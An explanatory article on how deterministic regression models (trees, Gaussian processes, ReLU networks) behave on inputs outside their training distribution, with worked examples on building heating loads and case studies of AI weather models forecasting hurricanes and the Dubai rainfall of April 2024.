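# Regression models on inputs outside their training distribution

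## What a regression model learns and where its data stop

Regression means predicting a numerical outcome from a set of inputs. A regression model is a function fitted to past examples that record both, then applied to new inputs whose outcomes are not yet known. For example, a model might predict a building's heating load from its dimensions, or tomorrow's temperature at each point on a map from today's atmosphere. A deterministic regression model returns one predicted value for each input, without estimating how uncertain that value is. Linear regression in its simplest use is deterministic, as are many of the neural networks and tree-based models that engineers and scientists fit to numerical data.

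The examples come from a probability distribution called the training distribution. People later use the model on whatever inputs they need predictions for. An input that is very unlikely or impossible under the training distribution is out of distribution. A deterministic model still returns a number for it, in the same format as for any other input. How wrong that number can be depends on what the fitting procedure optimizes and where the training data stop.

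### Squared error and the conditional mean

Most procedures choose the function with the smallest squared error, averaged over the training examples. Take a single input x and write Y for the outcome, which can vary even when x does not: two identical cars sell for different prices. Write μ(x) for the average outcome at x, the conditional mean, and suppose the model predicts some number c. Adding and subtracting μ(x) inside the square gives

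E[(Y − c)² | x] = E[(Y − μ(x))² | x] + 2(μ(x) − c) · E[Y − μ(x) | x] + (μ(x) − c)²

The middle term is zero because deviations from an average average to zero. The first term does not contain c, so the prediction affects only the last term, which is zero when c = μ(x). Squared-error training therefore pushes the prediction toward the conditional mean at every x for which there are data.

An average can describe the outcome badly. If a valve is equally likely to end up fully open or fully shut, the best prediction under squared error is half open, a state the valve never takes. Bishop (1994) argued in *Mixture density networks* that the outputs of neural networks trained on continuous variables approximate conditional averages, which give a very limited description of the target, especially when one input has several possible outcomes.

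The two remaining terms in the equation correspond to two kinds of uncertainty. The variance of Y around μ(x) is aleatoric uncertainty, noise in the outcome that no predictor using the same inputs can remove. The gap between c and μ(x) is due to epistemic uncertainty, ignorance of μ(x) that more data would reduce. A deterministic model outputs a prediction without an estimate of either kind of uncertainty.

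### Error in training and error in use

Let p(x) be the density of inputs in training, q(x) their density in use, and s²(x) the noise variance at x. If the relation between input and outcome stays the same, the expected squared errors of a model f in training and in use are

T(f) = ∫ p(x) [s²(x) + (f(x) − μ(x))²] dx

U(f) = ∫ q(x) [s²(x) + (f(x) − μ(x))²] dx

The bracket is identical and only the weights differ. Fitting makes T small. Whether U is small as well depends on the support of the training distribution, the region of input space where it puts any probability. (Chen and Xia (2026), in *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts*, give the exact definition: a point belongs to the support if every neighbourhood of it, however small, has positive probability.)

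Suppose that p is zero in some region A, but that 1% of inputs fall in A when the model is in use. Let f equal the conditional mean everywhere, and let g equal f outside A and f + 100 inside it. Then T(g) = T(f), so no amount of training data can distinguish the two models. Neither can a held-out test set drawn from the training distribution, as most are. But U(g) = U(f) + 0.01 × 100² = U(f) + 100. The offset of 100 in g could be made arbitrarily large without changing T(g), so a low training error sets no limit on the error in use.

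Where the training density p(x) is positive, the training error can limit the error in use. The density ratio q(x)/p(x) measures how much more or less likely an input is in use than in training, and some methods estimate it from samples. If the ratio never exceeds a number κ, then U(f) ≤ κ · T(f). *Learning to Extrapolate* (Netanyahu, Gupta and colleagues, 2023) proves this standard result. With κ = 5 and a training error of 2, the error in use is at most 10. If p(x) falls towards zero while q(x) does not, the ratio grows without bound, so no finite κ gives a guarantee.

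Theoretical work on shifted inputs often begins by excluding this case. *Deep Regression for Repeated Measurements under Covariate Shift* (2026) assumes that the support of the inputs in use lies inside the training support, and describes the assumption as widely adopted because the density ratio requires it. *Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations* (2019) gives a bound that allows for missing support. The bound consists of a reweighted training error and a penalty equal to the largest possible loss times a measure of how much support is missing. For squared error, the penalty is informative only if the outcome is bounded, because otherwise the largest possible loss is infinite.

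### Covariate shift, extrapolation and conditional shift

Domain shift means any difference between the training distribution and the distribution in use. Piratla (2022), in *Robustness, Evaluation and Adaptation of Machine Learning Models in the Wild*, splits the joint probability of input and outcome into the probability of the input times the probability of the outcome given the input, and classifies shifts by which factor changes. All the important cases can arise for a used-car dealer whose model predicts price from age, using data on cars between one and ten years old.

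Suppose the dealer moves to a poorer town where most cars on offer are eight or nine years old. The training data still include cars of every age on offer, though in different proportions, and a car of a given age sells for the same price as before. This is covariate shift with overlapping support. The average error may rise because most predictions are now for ages with few training examples, but the bound with κ still applies, and more data from the original distribution would help.

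The age of a forty-year-old car lies outside the support, so predicting its price is extrapolation. Ten times as many sales of cars under ten years old would not determine that price.

Conditional shift, which Piratla and also Chen and Xia call concept shift, is a change in the relation between the inputs and the output. For example, a shortage of new cars pushes up the price of every used one. A model that matched the old conditional mean perfectly is now off by the whole price rise. Detecting the problem requires new sale prices, because the used cars for sale have the same features as last year's.

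Extrapolation and conditional shift are hard to distinguish outside the support of the training distribution. Chen and Xia prove that a conditional probability is arbitrary wherever the training distribution has no mass, because it is defined only up to sets of probability zero. The new inputs fall in those sets. Asking whether the price relation for forty-year-old cars has "changed" since training therefore means comparing it with something the training distribution never defined. Chen and Xia avoid this problem by pairing inputs in use with nearby training inputs and comparing the outcomes within each pair. Their bound on the error in use assumes that the model's predictions change at a limited rate as the input moves.

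Pfister and Bühlmann (2024), in *Extrapolation-Aware Nonparametric Statistical Inference*, define extrapolation as inference about a conditional quantity, such as the conditional mean, outside the support, and show that the data do not identify it there without a further assumption. The assumption can be a formula that holds everywhere, such as a straight line, a property of shape, such as smoothness or periodicity, or a mechanism, such as a physical law. They propose the modest assumption that outside the data, the function changes no faster and no slower than it did somewhere inside them. Suppose the average price of a car falls by between €500 and €2,000 a year over the ages on record, and a ten-year-old car costs €6,000. A twelve-year-old one should then cost between €2,000 and €5,000, which seems reasonable. For a forty-year-old car, the same rule gives a range from minus €54,000 to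 minus €9,000, while a real one may sell to a collector for more than it cost new. The bounds are derived correctly, but the assumption behind them is false for old cars.

### Familiar values in an unfamiliar combination

Range checks on single features would catch the forty-year-old car but miss a more common problem, new combinations of familiar values. *To what extent should we trust AI models when they extrapolate?* (Yousefzadeh and Cao, 2022) gives the hypothetical example of a clinical model trained on patients aged 25 to 60, where the Hispanic patients are all between 30 and 40. A 50-year-old Hispanic patient would pass separate checks on age and ethnicity, even though the training data contain no Hispanic patients of that age. Netanyahu and colleagues call such inputs out-of-combination and treat them as a special case of out-of-support inputs, in which the training data cover each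 part separately but the joint distribution does not cover the combination.

Linear regression lets us calculate this effect exactly. Suppose we have 100 buildings and two features, floor area and heated volume, both standardised to mean 0 and standard deviation 1, with a correlation of 0.95. A building at (2, 2) is large in both features, while one at (2, −2) has a very large floor area and a very small volume. In both buildings, each feature is two standard deviations from its mean.

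The Mahalanobis distance measures how far a point lies from the centre of the data in units of the data's own spread in that direction. For two standardised features with correlation r, its square is

D² = (x₁² − 2r·x₁x₂ + x₂²) / (1 − r²)

At (2, 2) this is (8 − 7.6)/0.0975 = 4.1, and at (2, −2) it is (8 + 7.6)/0.0975 = 160. The data form a long thin cloud along the diagonal, with a standard deviation of 1.40 lengthwise and 0.22 across. Both buildings are 2.83 units from the centre, but the one at (2, 2) is two standard deviations away along the cloud, while the one at (2, −2) is 12.6 standard deviations away across it.

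The step to the precision of the prediction is short. A linear fit estimates the average outcome at the centre of the data with variance σ²/n, where σ is the standard deviation of the noise and n the number of points. The errors in the fitted slopes add a further σ²D²/(n − 1) at distance D. The variance of the fitted mean is thus σ²h, with

h = 1/n + D²/(n − 1)

The quantity h is the point's leverage. It never exceeds 1 for a training point, but it can for a new point. With three fitted coefficients and 100 training points, the average leverage of the training points is 0.03.

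| | Building at (2, 2) | Building at (2, −2) |
|---|---|---|
| Squared Mahalanobis distance | 4.1 | 160 |
| Leverage | 0.05 | 1.6 |
| Standard error of the fitted mean, in units of σ | 0.23 | 1.28 |
| Standard error for a new outcome, in units of σ | 1.03 | 1.62 |

The third row is epistemic uncertainty, and the last adds the aleatoric noise to give √(1 + h). Nearly all the uncertainty for the ordinary building is noise, but for the odd one, uncertainty about the mean is larger than the noise. More buildings of the usual kind would reduce that uncertainty even for the odd building, and about 3,100 of them would bring the leverage at (2, −2) down to 0.05.

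All of this holds only if the true relation is linear. Suppose it also contains a term of 0.5σ times (x₁ − x₂)², perhaps because oddly shaped buildings lose more heat. The two features nearly coincide among the training buildings, so the term adds only 0.05σ on average, far too little to notice in 100 noisy points. At (2, −2) it adds 8σ. The linear fit would miss there by about eight noise standard deviations, although its textbook standard error would be only 1.28.

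A two-by-two table shows the same dependence on form. A field yields 2 tonnes with neither fertiliser nor irrigation, 3 with fertiliser alone and 4 with irrigation alone. Nobody has tried both together, which would yield 5 if the effects add and 6 if they multiply. The three known yields fit either rule. Netanyahu and colleagues generalise the multiplicative case, proving that when the true function has a suitable product structure and training covers the other three blocks of such a table, the error in the missing block stays bounded. *Distributional Extrapolation for Interactions* (2026) also relies on a structural assumption, but allows any number of factors, with training data that vary one factor at a time and a model that must predict every combination.

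### The convex hull as a test

One way to flag such inputs is to find the convex hull of the training data, the smallest convex shape that contains every point, and call everything outside it extrapolation. In two dimensions, the hull is the shape a rubber band makes when stretched around pins placed at the points. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation (REx)* (2020) adopted this definition of extrapolation. In the building example, the method correctly flags (2, −2), which lies far outside the hull.

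The convex hull test stops working as the number of features grows. *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation* (Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun, 2021) starts from a 1988 theorem about points spread evenly through a ball in d dimensions. In the limit of large d, a new point almost surely falls inside the convex hull of the earlier points if there are more than 2^(d/2)/d of them, and almost surely outside if there are fewer. At d = 100, that threshold is about 11 trillion points. The researchers found the same pattern in real images. They took the 512 numbers that a pretrained network computes for each image and kept a random subset. With 10 numbers, 90 to 95 per cent of test images lay inside the hull of the training images. With 30, the share fell to 14 per cent for handwritten digits and to 1 per cent or less for two collections of photographs.

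The test images came from the same source as the training images, and networks classify such images very well. If nearly every new point lies outside the hull and most predictions there are good, being outside the hull is not much of a warning. Balestriero and colleagues draw this conclusion and ask for a better geometric definition. Part of the problem is that the hull is computed from a finite sample, whereas the support is a property of the whole distribution. A new draw from the training distribution is in the support almost by definition, but in high dimension it is outside the hull anyway. The hull can also include regions with no data. If the data cover only people under 20 and over 60, for example, a forty-year-old is inside it.

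Yousefzadeh and Cao accept that a point outside the hull can still be in distribution. But they want models to report such points, and to pass those far outside it to human experts, arguing that both people and models make more mistakes there. Their advice suits tables with few features better than images. Even in a dataset with 23 features and more than a million samples, they found a considerable share of test points outside the hull.

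Bonnasse-Gahot (2022), in *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks*, disputes the premise that the relevant space is high-dimensional. He compressed the 128 numbers in the last hidden layer of small image classifiers and found that 4 to 8 dimensions preserved their accuracy. In that reduced space, almost every test image fell inside the convex hull of the training data. With 16 dimensions about half did, so he could compare hull membership with distance to the nearest training example as predictors of mistakes. Distance was more reliable. Images inside the hull but far from any training example were more prone to error, and images just outside it but close to one were usually classified correctly. The evidence comes from classifiers of digits and small photographs, and one group of weak models did not fit the pattern under some distance measures.

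In regression, an input's distance from the training data also does not determine the size of the error. At (2, −2), the linear fit may be right to within about 1.28σ or wrong by 8σ, depending on the true relation and the form of the function chosen for the fit.

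## What each kind of model predicts for a building with more glass than any in the data

Tests on 768 simulated buildings show how much the choice of function matters. Each building has eight features, including its glazing ratio, and the models predict its heating load in kWh/m². In *Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift*, Lawal, Pasbanigoloojeh and Bilbis (2026) trained models only on buildings with a glazing ratio of up to 25% and tested them on the 240 buildings with a ratio of 40%. This is like an architect using a model to assess a design with more glass than any building in the simulations.

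To isolate the effect of glass, Lawal and colleagues set the glazing of every training building to each value in turn and averaged the predictions at that value. The observed average at 40% glazing was 25.4 kWh/m².

| Model | Average prediction at 40% glazing (kWh/m²) | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Two tree-based models | 22.8 | −2.6 |
| Deep ensemble of neural networks | 24.5 | −0.9 |
| Gaussian process | 21.9 | −3.5 |

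These averages come from a single random split, although repeated runs gave consistent results for the tree models. All three predictions are too low, but none looks implausible for a building.

Three invented buildings, identical except for their glazing, are enough to illustrate the arithmetic behind each number. Their heating loads are 16 with no glass, 19 with 10% glass and 22 with 25%.

### Trees return the value of the outermost leaf

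A decision tree uses thresholds on the features to divide the training examples into small groups called leaves. Its prediction for a new input is the average outcome in the leaf where that input lands. For the three invented buildings, a fully grown tree splits at 5% and 17.5% glazing, halfway between neighbouring values. Buildings with 40% and 90% glazing are both above 17.5%, so they land in the same leaf as the 25% building, and the tree predicts 22 for each.

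Practitioners usually combine many trees. A random forest averages trees grown on random resamples of the data, while gradient boosting adds trees one at a time, fitting each to the remaining errors. Every tree's prediction is constant beyond its last split, so the average or sum is too. In the glazing test, a random forest and a boosted model both predicted 22.8 at 40% glazing, the value they had learned at 25%.

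The trees' prediction intervals didn't change either, because they come from the same leaves. The 95% intervals contained the true load for only 2 to 4% of the buildings with 40% glazing. Some of these methods widen their intervals using errors on held-out buildings, but those buildings also had at most 25% glazing, where the predictions were good.

A random forest can never predict more than the highest outcome in its training data, because it only averages those outcomes. Boosted trees can exceed that maximum for a new combination of familiar values. One-split trees boosted for long enough on the three known yields in the fertiliser and irrigation table learn that fertiliser adds 1 tonne and irrigation adds 2, and predict 5 tonnes for the untried pair. Boosting does not help when a single feature goes beyond its training range. *TabularMath* (2026) tested nine methods on tables built from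 100 families of school maths problems. On questions whose answers lay beyond the training range, the tree ensembles answered at most 0.2% correctly.

### A Gaussian process returns to its prior mean

A Gaussian process treats the unknown function as random. Before any data arrive, the modeller gives it a prior mean m, often the average outcome, and a kernel k, a formula for how strongly the outcomes at two inputs are correlated. With training inputs x₁ to xₙ, the prediction at x is

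m + a₁·k(x, x₁) + … + aₙ·k(x, xₙ)

Fitting sets the weights a₁ to aₙ so that the curve passes through the training outcomes, or near them if they are noisy. A kernel is stationary if it depends only on the separation between two inputs. The common stationary kernels fall towards zero as the separation grows, while the weights stay fixed, so the prediction approaches m far from all the data.

Let m be 19, the average of the three invented loads, and let the correlation between buildings d percentage points apart be exp(−d²/200). This is the widely used radial basis function kernel with a length-scale of 10 points. The nearest training building is 15 points away from a building with 40% glazing, so the correlation between them is 0.32. If it were the only training building, the prediction would be 19 + 0.32 × (22 − 19) = 20.0. With all three buildings the prediction is 19.9, and at 60% glazing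 it is 19.0. The model therefore predicts that a building needs less heat at 40% glazing than at 25%, even though heating load rose with glazing throughout the data. The real Gaussian process's prediction fell to 21.9 because it also moved back towards the mean.

The Gaussian process does give a high uncertainty for the invented building at 40%, with a standard deviation 94% of what it would be with no data.

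Both the prediction and the uncertainty depend heavily on the kernel. With a length-scale of 30 points instead of 10, the prediction at 40% glass is 22.1 rather than 19.9, though both curves pass exactly through all three training buildings. In the real data, when Lawal and colleagues replaced the default kernel with whichever one did best on held-out buildings inside the training range, the share of buildings with 40% glass that fell inside the 95% intervals rose from 8% to 48%. On another dataset in the same benchmark, choosing the kernel this way lowered coverage.

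### ReLU networks continue in a straight line

A neural network passes its inputs through layers of units. Each unit computes a weighted sum and then applies a fixed function to it, the activation. The most common choice in regression networks is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which returns the sum if it is positive and zero otherwise. Two such units fit the three invented buildings exactly, where x is the glazing in per cent:

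f(x) = 16 + 0.3·max(0, x) − 0.1·max(0, x − 10)

Above 10% glazing, both units stay active and the slope is a constant 0.2, so the prediction is 25 at 40% and 37 at 100%.

The network would fit the training data equally well with a third unit, −0.2·max(0, x − 25), because that unit is zero for all three buildings. The unit would hold the prediction at 22 for any x above 25. A ReLU network can represent both continuations, so the architecture alone does not determine which one a trained network will follow.

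*How Neural Networks Extrapolate* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) proves that, for a two-layer ReLU network trained by gradient descent on squared error, the slope of the prediction approaches a constant as the input moves away from the origin in any fixed direction. The gap between the slope and that constant shrinks at least as fast as 1/t, where t is the distance from the origin. The constant depends on the direction and the training data. The proof assumes an infinitely wide network and infinitely small training steps, but the paper also reports experiments with ordinary networks of many depths and widths. Straight lines fitted to their predictions outside the training data always had an R² above 0.99, where 1 is a perfect fit. The predictions became straight almost as soon as they left the training range.

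In the infinite-width limit, the trained network's prediction, averaged over random starting weights, follows the same weighted-sum formula as a Gaussian process with a prior mean of zero. The network's architecture determines the kernel, which is called the neural tangent kernel. For a ReLU network without normalisation, this kernel grows with the size of the input, so the prediction generally grows too.

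The deep ensemble in the glazing test was five ReLU networks trained from different random starts. Its average prediction, 24.5, continued the upward trend and was closest to the true value.

A straight continuation is right only if the true relation is straight beyond the training data. *Exactness at Inference* (Rocha, Dutra and colleagues, 2026) uses the example of y = x² with training data between −3 and 3. The slope at the upper edge is 6, so a ReLU network continues roughly as 6x − 9, which gives about 27 at x = 6, where the true value is 36. With y = |x|, whose only bend lies inside the training range, a ReLU network extrapolates with almost no error.

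Xu and colleagues proved that the idealised network recovers a linear relation if the training inputs extend in every direction from the origin. In their experiments, errors were much larger when one feature was constant or took only positive values. Linear regression needs less varied data because it uses one slope per feature everywhere, whereas a network can learn a different slope in each direction. The condition also fails when some combinations of features are missing, so the theorem does not guarantee accurate predictions for the earlier building with a large floor area and a small volume, even if the true relation is linear.

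Networks with other activations extrapolate differently. Rocha and colleagues also fitted y = x² with sigmoid units, which level off at both ends, and the predictions flattened out near 20 on one side and 23 on the other. With GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU common in language models, the predictions grew on both sides. The GELU network followed the parabola more closely than the other two between −6 and 6, but at x = 200 it predicted about 1,100 when the true value is 40,000. In *A Special Case of Quadratic Extrapolation Under the Neural Tangent Kernel*, Kim (2025) found that, under the same theory, even ReLU networks can extrapolate quadratically when the new input lies very close to the origin.

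### High-dimensional inputs and the drift to a constant

As inputs become less familiar, neural networks for images and text often move toward a constant prediction rather than continuing along a sloping line. In *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023) trained networks on eight datasets and tested them on increasingly unfamiliar inputs, such as blurred faces and sketches in place of photographs. They measured unfamiliarity by training a separate classifier to tell the new inputs from the training inputs. The more easily the classifier could do this, the closer the networks' predictions came to the best constant prediction, the one that minimises the training loss when a model ignores its input. Under squared error, that constant is the average training outcome.

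Kang and colleagues traced the drift to a weakening signal inside the network. The weights of a trained network respond mainly to patterns that occur in the training data. An unfamiliar image matches those patterns poorly, so its signal shrinks from layer to layer. The output then depends mostly on the bias terms, which are constants that each layer adds regardless of the input. Suppose the bias terms together give 19 and the signal from familiar inputs moves the output up or down by at most 3. If unfamiliar inputs produce a tenth of that signal, their predictions lie between 18.7 and 19.3.

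The bias terms need not add up to the average outcome, but in the networks that Kang and colleagues examined, they came close to the best constant prediction. Similarly, Rubruck, Bauer and colleagues (2024) proved in *Early learning of the optimal constant solution in neural networks and humans* that deep linear networks with bias terms learn the best constant before they learn to use the input. They observed the same early phase in larger image networks.

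Predictions don't always drift towards the average. When Kang and colleagues added speckled noise to photographs of faces, a network that predicts age gave older ages instead, perhaps because it had learned to treat uneven texture as wrinkles. Blurring the same photographs did move its predictions towards the average. Only two of the eight datasets had continuous outcomes, so the evidence for this drift in regression is limited.

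Linear growth and drift to a constant can both occur because inputs can differ from the training data in different ways. In a ReLU network without bias terms, doubling every input doubles the output. Xu and colleagues studied inputs that move ever further out in a fixed direction, where the signal keeps growing. Blurring a photograph or replacing it with a sketch keeps the pixel values at about the same size but arranges them in a pattern that doesn't match the weights, so the signal shrinks.

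The number of inputs also affects how a neural network extrapolates. Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne (2025) point out in *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation* that with very many inputs, the neural tangent kernel of a ReLU network is nearly constant until the inputs become large, so most unfamiliar inputs may lie where the prediction hardly changes. Rocha and colleagues expect predictions to grow mainly in networks with few inputs, an unbounded output and no normalisation layers, which rescale the signal inside the network. The glazing networks had only eight inputs, and their predictions continued the trend.

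Ziomek and colleagues also studied the effect of adding such a layer on purpose. Layer normalisation subtracts the average of a layer's outputs for one input and divides by their standard deviation. Outputs of 1 and 3 become −1 and 1, and so do outputs of 100 and 300, which removes the growth. Ziomek and colleagues proved that, in the infinite-width limit, one such layer anywhere in the network keeps the average prediction over random starts bounded for every input and every training set. Without one, some training sets lead to predictions that grow without limit.

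They then trained small networks to predict how far a protein's structure deviates from a reference, using proteins with a surface area below 20,000 square ångströms, and tested them on larger ones. On the large proteins, networks with layer normalisation reached an R² of 0.50, compared with 0.31 for the same networks without it and 0.27 for XGBoost, a form of boosted trees. On small proteins, all three scored between 0.58 and 0.61.

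### The data do not choose between the model types

Continuing the trend worked best for the glazed buildings, but on the large proteins the networks did better when a normalisation layer kept them from continuing it. Boosted trees are also flat beyond the data, yet they did worst on the proteins, so flatness alone was not enough. The deep ensemble did well on glazing, but its average error over all seven datasets in Lawal and colleagues' benchmark was about twice that of the best tree-based model. Lawal and colleagues conclude that the ranking depends on which model's behaviour beyond the data happens to match the physics.

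Testing on held-out examples from the training distribution cannot show which model to choose for a building with more glass. The tree, the Gaussian process and the network all fit the three invented buildings without error, but they predict 22, 19.9 and 25 at 40% glazing because they are different types of model (and, for the Gaussian process, because of the kernel). Rocha and colleagues add that a prediction near the average can be more dangerous than one far outside the usual range, because people are less likely to question it.

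*Beyond Limits* proposes a better test, leave-boundary-out validation, which holds out the edge of the training data and picks the model that best predicts it. Suppose we hide the invented building with 25% glazing and fit a tree and a straight line to the other two. The tree predicts a load of 19 for the hidden building and the line predicts 23.5. The true load is 22, so the test favours the line. This is useful evidence if heating load keeps rising beyond 25% much as it did before, an assumption close to the one Pfister and Bühlmann make about rates of change. If the load instead levelled off at 25%, the test would still favour the line, even though its predictions beyond that point would be wrong.

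Another approach is to give the model information about the form of the relation. In *Machine and deep learning performance in out-of-distribution regressions*, Shmuel, Glickman and Lazebnik (2024) ran more than 40,000 tests on 15 real-world datasets. They compared linear regression, random forests, XGBoost, support vector machines, nearest-neighbour averages and two systems that choose models automatically, on inputs inside and outside the training distribution. They then added features from symbolic regression, a method that searches for a formula that fits the data. On out-of-distribution inputs, these features improved conventional machine-learning models by 3.70% on average and deep-learning models by 10.20%, without worsening predictions on in-distribution inputs.

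The larger gain for deep learning fits the mechanisms above. If a feature contains x², a ReLU network can continue a parabola by extending a straight line in that feature, while a tree still returns a leaf average. Shmuel and colleagues did not test this explanation, and the gains are modest for both groups. The features also come from formulas fitted to the same training data, so they can have the wrong form outside its range.

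The prior knowledge can also come from other data. TabPFN, a neural network pretrained on large numbers of artificial tables, was the only tabular method in *TabularMath* with a positive median R² on answers beyond the training range, at 0.76. Its predictions followed the trend, but it got only 7.8% of those answers exactly right, and none in 70 of the 100 problem families.

Lawal and colleagues list physical constraints and a few measurements from the new conditions as ways to supply what the training data lack. If a simulator is available, taking a measurement may be easier than adding a constraint. One run at 40% glazing would be enough to distinguish a load of 19.9 from one of 22 or 25.

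## A weather model trained without strong hurricanes

Researchers at the University of Chicago and elsewhere trained a global weather model on 37 years of records with the strongest tropical storms removed, then tested it on such storms. Lawal and colleagues used much the same method with buildings, leaving out those with the most glass.

The model, NVIDIA's FourCastNet, describes the atmosphere with 20 variables, such as wind and pressure, on a grid of about a million points. From the state of the atmosphere x(t), it computes a single predicted state six hours later:

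x(t + 6 h) = M(x(t))

To look further ahead, forecasters feed the prediction back in as the next input, so a five-day forecast takes 20 steps. Each step is a deterministic regression with no equations of motion, and an error in one step becomes part of the input to the next. The model is trained on ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather that combines observations with a physics-based model.

### Five training sets and 25 models

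In *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?* (2025), Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues tested whether this network could learn about strong storms from weaker ones. Normal sea-level pressure is about 1,013 hectopascals (hPa), and stronger tropical cyclones (hurricanes or typhoons) have lower pressure at their centres. In ERA5, central pressures below 988 hPa correspond roughly to Categories 3 to 5 on the hurricane scale. Sun and colleagues deleted every training sample in which the pressure fell below 988 hPa anywhere between 30°S and 30°N. They also deleted the two samples before each one, so that no strong storm could appear as the target for an earlier input.

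The deletion removed a quarter of the data, which could by itself make a model worse. A control set, Rand, therefore lost the same number of samples at random but kept every strong storm. Two other sets lost strong storms from only one ocean basin.

| Training set | Samples left out | Forecasts for Category 5 storms |
|---|---|---|
| Full | None | Storms intensify, though somewhat too little |
| Rand | A random quarter, none with a strong tropical storm | Much the same as Full |
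| noTC | All with a strong tropical storm | Pressure barely falls below 980 hPa |
| noWP | Those with a strong storm in the western Pacific | Western Pacific storms intensify, but less than with Full |
| noNA | Those with a strong storm in the North Atlantic | North Atlantic storms intensify, but less than with Full |

Sun and colleagues trained 25 models, five on each training set, from different random starting weights. Each model took about a week to train on four GPUs. They tested the models on the 20 storms from 2018 to 2023 whose pressure in ERA5 stayed below 970 hPa for at least 12 hours, which is how the study defines Category 5. For each storm, they ran every model from 51 slightly different starting states, which gives 255 forecasts per storm for each training set.

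The noTC models scored about as well as the others on ordinary weather, both globally and in the tropics, and did as well on Category 1 and 2 storms. They also predicted the tracks of the Category 5 storms about as accurately as the Full models did, since storms are steered by large-scale winds, which are not rare. The noTC models are a real counterpart to the invented model g, whose error showed only outside the training data.

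The models differed in their forecasts of storm strength. In 2023, Hurricane Lee's winds rose by 140 km/h within 24 hours. Nearly all the Full and Rand forecasts had Lee's pressure falling below 970 hPa, about a day late. Every noTC forecast had Lee weakening at first and then strengthening very slowly, with its pressure staying above 980 hPa for all five days.

The other storms followed the same pattern. When Sun and colleagues started the noTC models a day before a storm crossed 988 hPa, the forecasts had some skill for the first day, and then the intensification almost stalled. When the models started a day after the crossing, from a state already out of distribution, they forecast weakening. A few forecasts did reach 970 hPa, but only because the simulation became unstable. Sun and colleagues describe the models as relaxing towards the intensities in their training data. This resembles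 the drift towards a constant that Kang and colleagues found in image networks, although Sun and colleagues did not trace the mechanism inside FourCastNet.

Forecasters often read disagreement within an ensemble as uncertainty, but all 255 noTC forecasts for Lee showed the storm weakening, so nothing in them indicated the error. Anyone relying on them would have prepared for a moderate Category 3 storm at most. Sun and colleagues call false negatives like this the worst type of error for such decisions.

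### The same pressure with different winds

The noTC models were still trained on many storms with pressures below 988 hPa, because the deletion applied only to the tropics and storms in the middle latitudes often reach pressures that low. These storms did not help the models forecast strong hurricanes.

A rough calculation shows how two storms can share a central pressure and differ in almost everything else. Well above the surface, the wind speed V in a circular storm approximately satisfies

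V²/r + fV = g·s

where r is the distance from the centre, s is the slope of a surface of equal pressure, g is gravity and f measures the effect of the Earth's rotation, which grows towards the poles. Meteorologists call this gradient-wind balance. Take two invented storms, both with a central pressure of 988 hPa, which corresponds to a dip of about 200 metres in the pressure surface. In a hurricane at 20° latitude, the dip might extend 100 km from the centre, and in a mid-latitude storm at 50°, 1,000 km. Halfway out, multiplying the equation by r gives the same right-hand side for both:

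V² + r·f·V = 980

The product r·f is about 2.5 m/s in the hurricane and 56 m/s in the mid-latitude storm, so the wind is about 30 m/s in the hurricane and 14 m/s in the other storm.

In the ERA5 data, Sun and colleagues found that wind speed in the tropics rises markedly as pressure falls below 1,000 hPa. In the middle latitudes the link is much looser, and low pressure often occurs with light winds. Tropical cyclones are also driven by heat from condensing water vapour, while mid-latitude storms draw their energy from the contrast between warm and cold air. In a later article for SIAM News, Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues add that the training data included strong winds as well as low pressures from mid-latitude storms.

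So the combination was unfamiliar, as with the building that had a large floor area and a small volume. The comparison of distributions supports this explanation but does not prove it, because Sun and colleagues did not run an experiment that changed the winds while keeping the pressures the same.

Sun and colleagues conclude that the noTC forecasts failed mainly because the training data lacked samples of comparable strength. They also checked whether the network failed because it had not learned the physics. Within about 200 km of the storm's centre, the noTC forecasts violate gradient-wind balance. But the Full forecasts violate it to a similar degree, and the Full models predict Category 5 storms fairly well. Forcing a model to respect the balance might therefore not fix its forecasts of unseen storms.

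### Strong storms from another ocean

The models trained without strong storms in one basin did much better in that basin than the noTC models. They forecast intensification for every storm in the test, from both early and late starts, and many of the predicted pressures fell well below 970 hPa. For 3 of the 13 western Pacific storms, the noWP models did about as well as the Full ones.

This surprised Sun and colleagues, because the inputs implicitly contain the location, so a network could have learned to associate strong storms with one ocean. They suggest that the remaining gap may come from training on fewer strong storms. About half of the samples deleted from noTC came from the western Pacific and only 9% from the North Atlantic, so the noNA models still trained on most of the world's strong storms.

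Both basins are in the tropics, though. The experiment shows that the model can generalize across longitudes, but leaves unclear whether mid-latitude storms didn't help because of their different dynamics or their different latitude. A rainstorm in Dubai gives some evidence on this question.

### Dubai's rain in April 2024

On 16 April 2024, Dubai Airport recorded 144 mm of rain, about a year and a half's worth, according to *Unprecedented rainfall in the United Arab Emirates* by Magnusson, Hewson and Chevallier. In ERA5, which averages out local peaks, the rain over a 100 km square around the city reached 60 mm in 12 hours. The highest value there in the training data of the main AI weather models was 33 mm.

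*Predicting Beyond Training Data via Extrapolation versus Translocation* (Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues, 2025) examined forecasts from three such models. Five days ahead, Google DeepMind's GraphCast and the European weather centre's AIFS both predicted a peak above 50 mm. The third, FuXi, got the timing and place right but predicted only about 25 mm.

A forecast of 50 mm near Dubai, where the record is 33 mm, may be an example of what Sun and colleagues call translocation, which is learning from events elsewhere that are at least as strong and have similar dynamics. They contrast this with extrapolation, which is learning from weaker events near Dubai. The humidity and the northward wind at low altitude were each near the top of their local range but within it. Their combination, a very large northward flow of moisture, had never occurred near Dubai in the training period. However, the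 training data contained many cyclones between 20° and 50°N with that combination and at least as much rain.

To find out which mechanism was at work, Sun and colleagues capped the rain at 30 mm in 12 hours in GraphCast's training data for all similar storms outside the Dubai area. They left the Dubai data unchanged and trained the existing model further. Its Dubai forecast fell to slightly above 30 mm, whereas the cap should have made no difference if GraphCast had extrapolated from Dubai's own weaker storms. The altered model still predicted the winds and pressures correctly, and its global accuracy on 72 other dates hardly changed.

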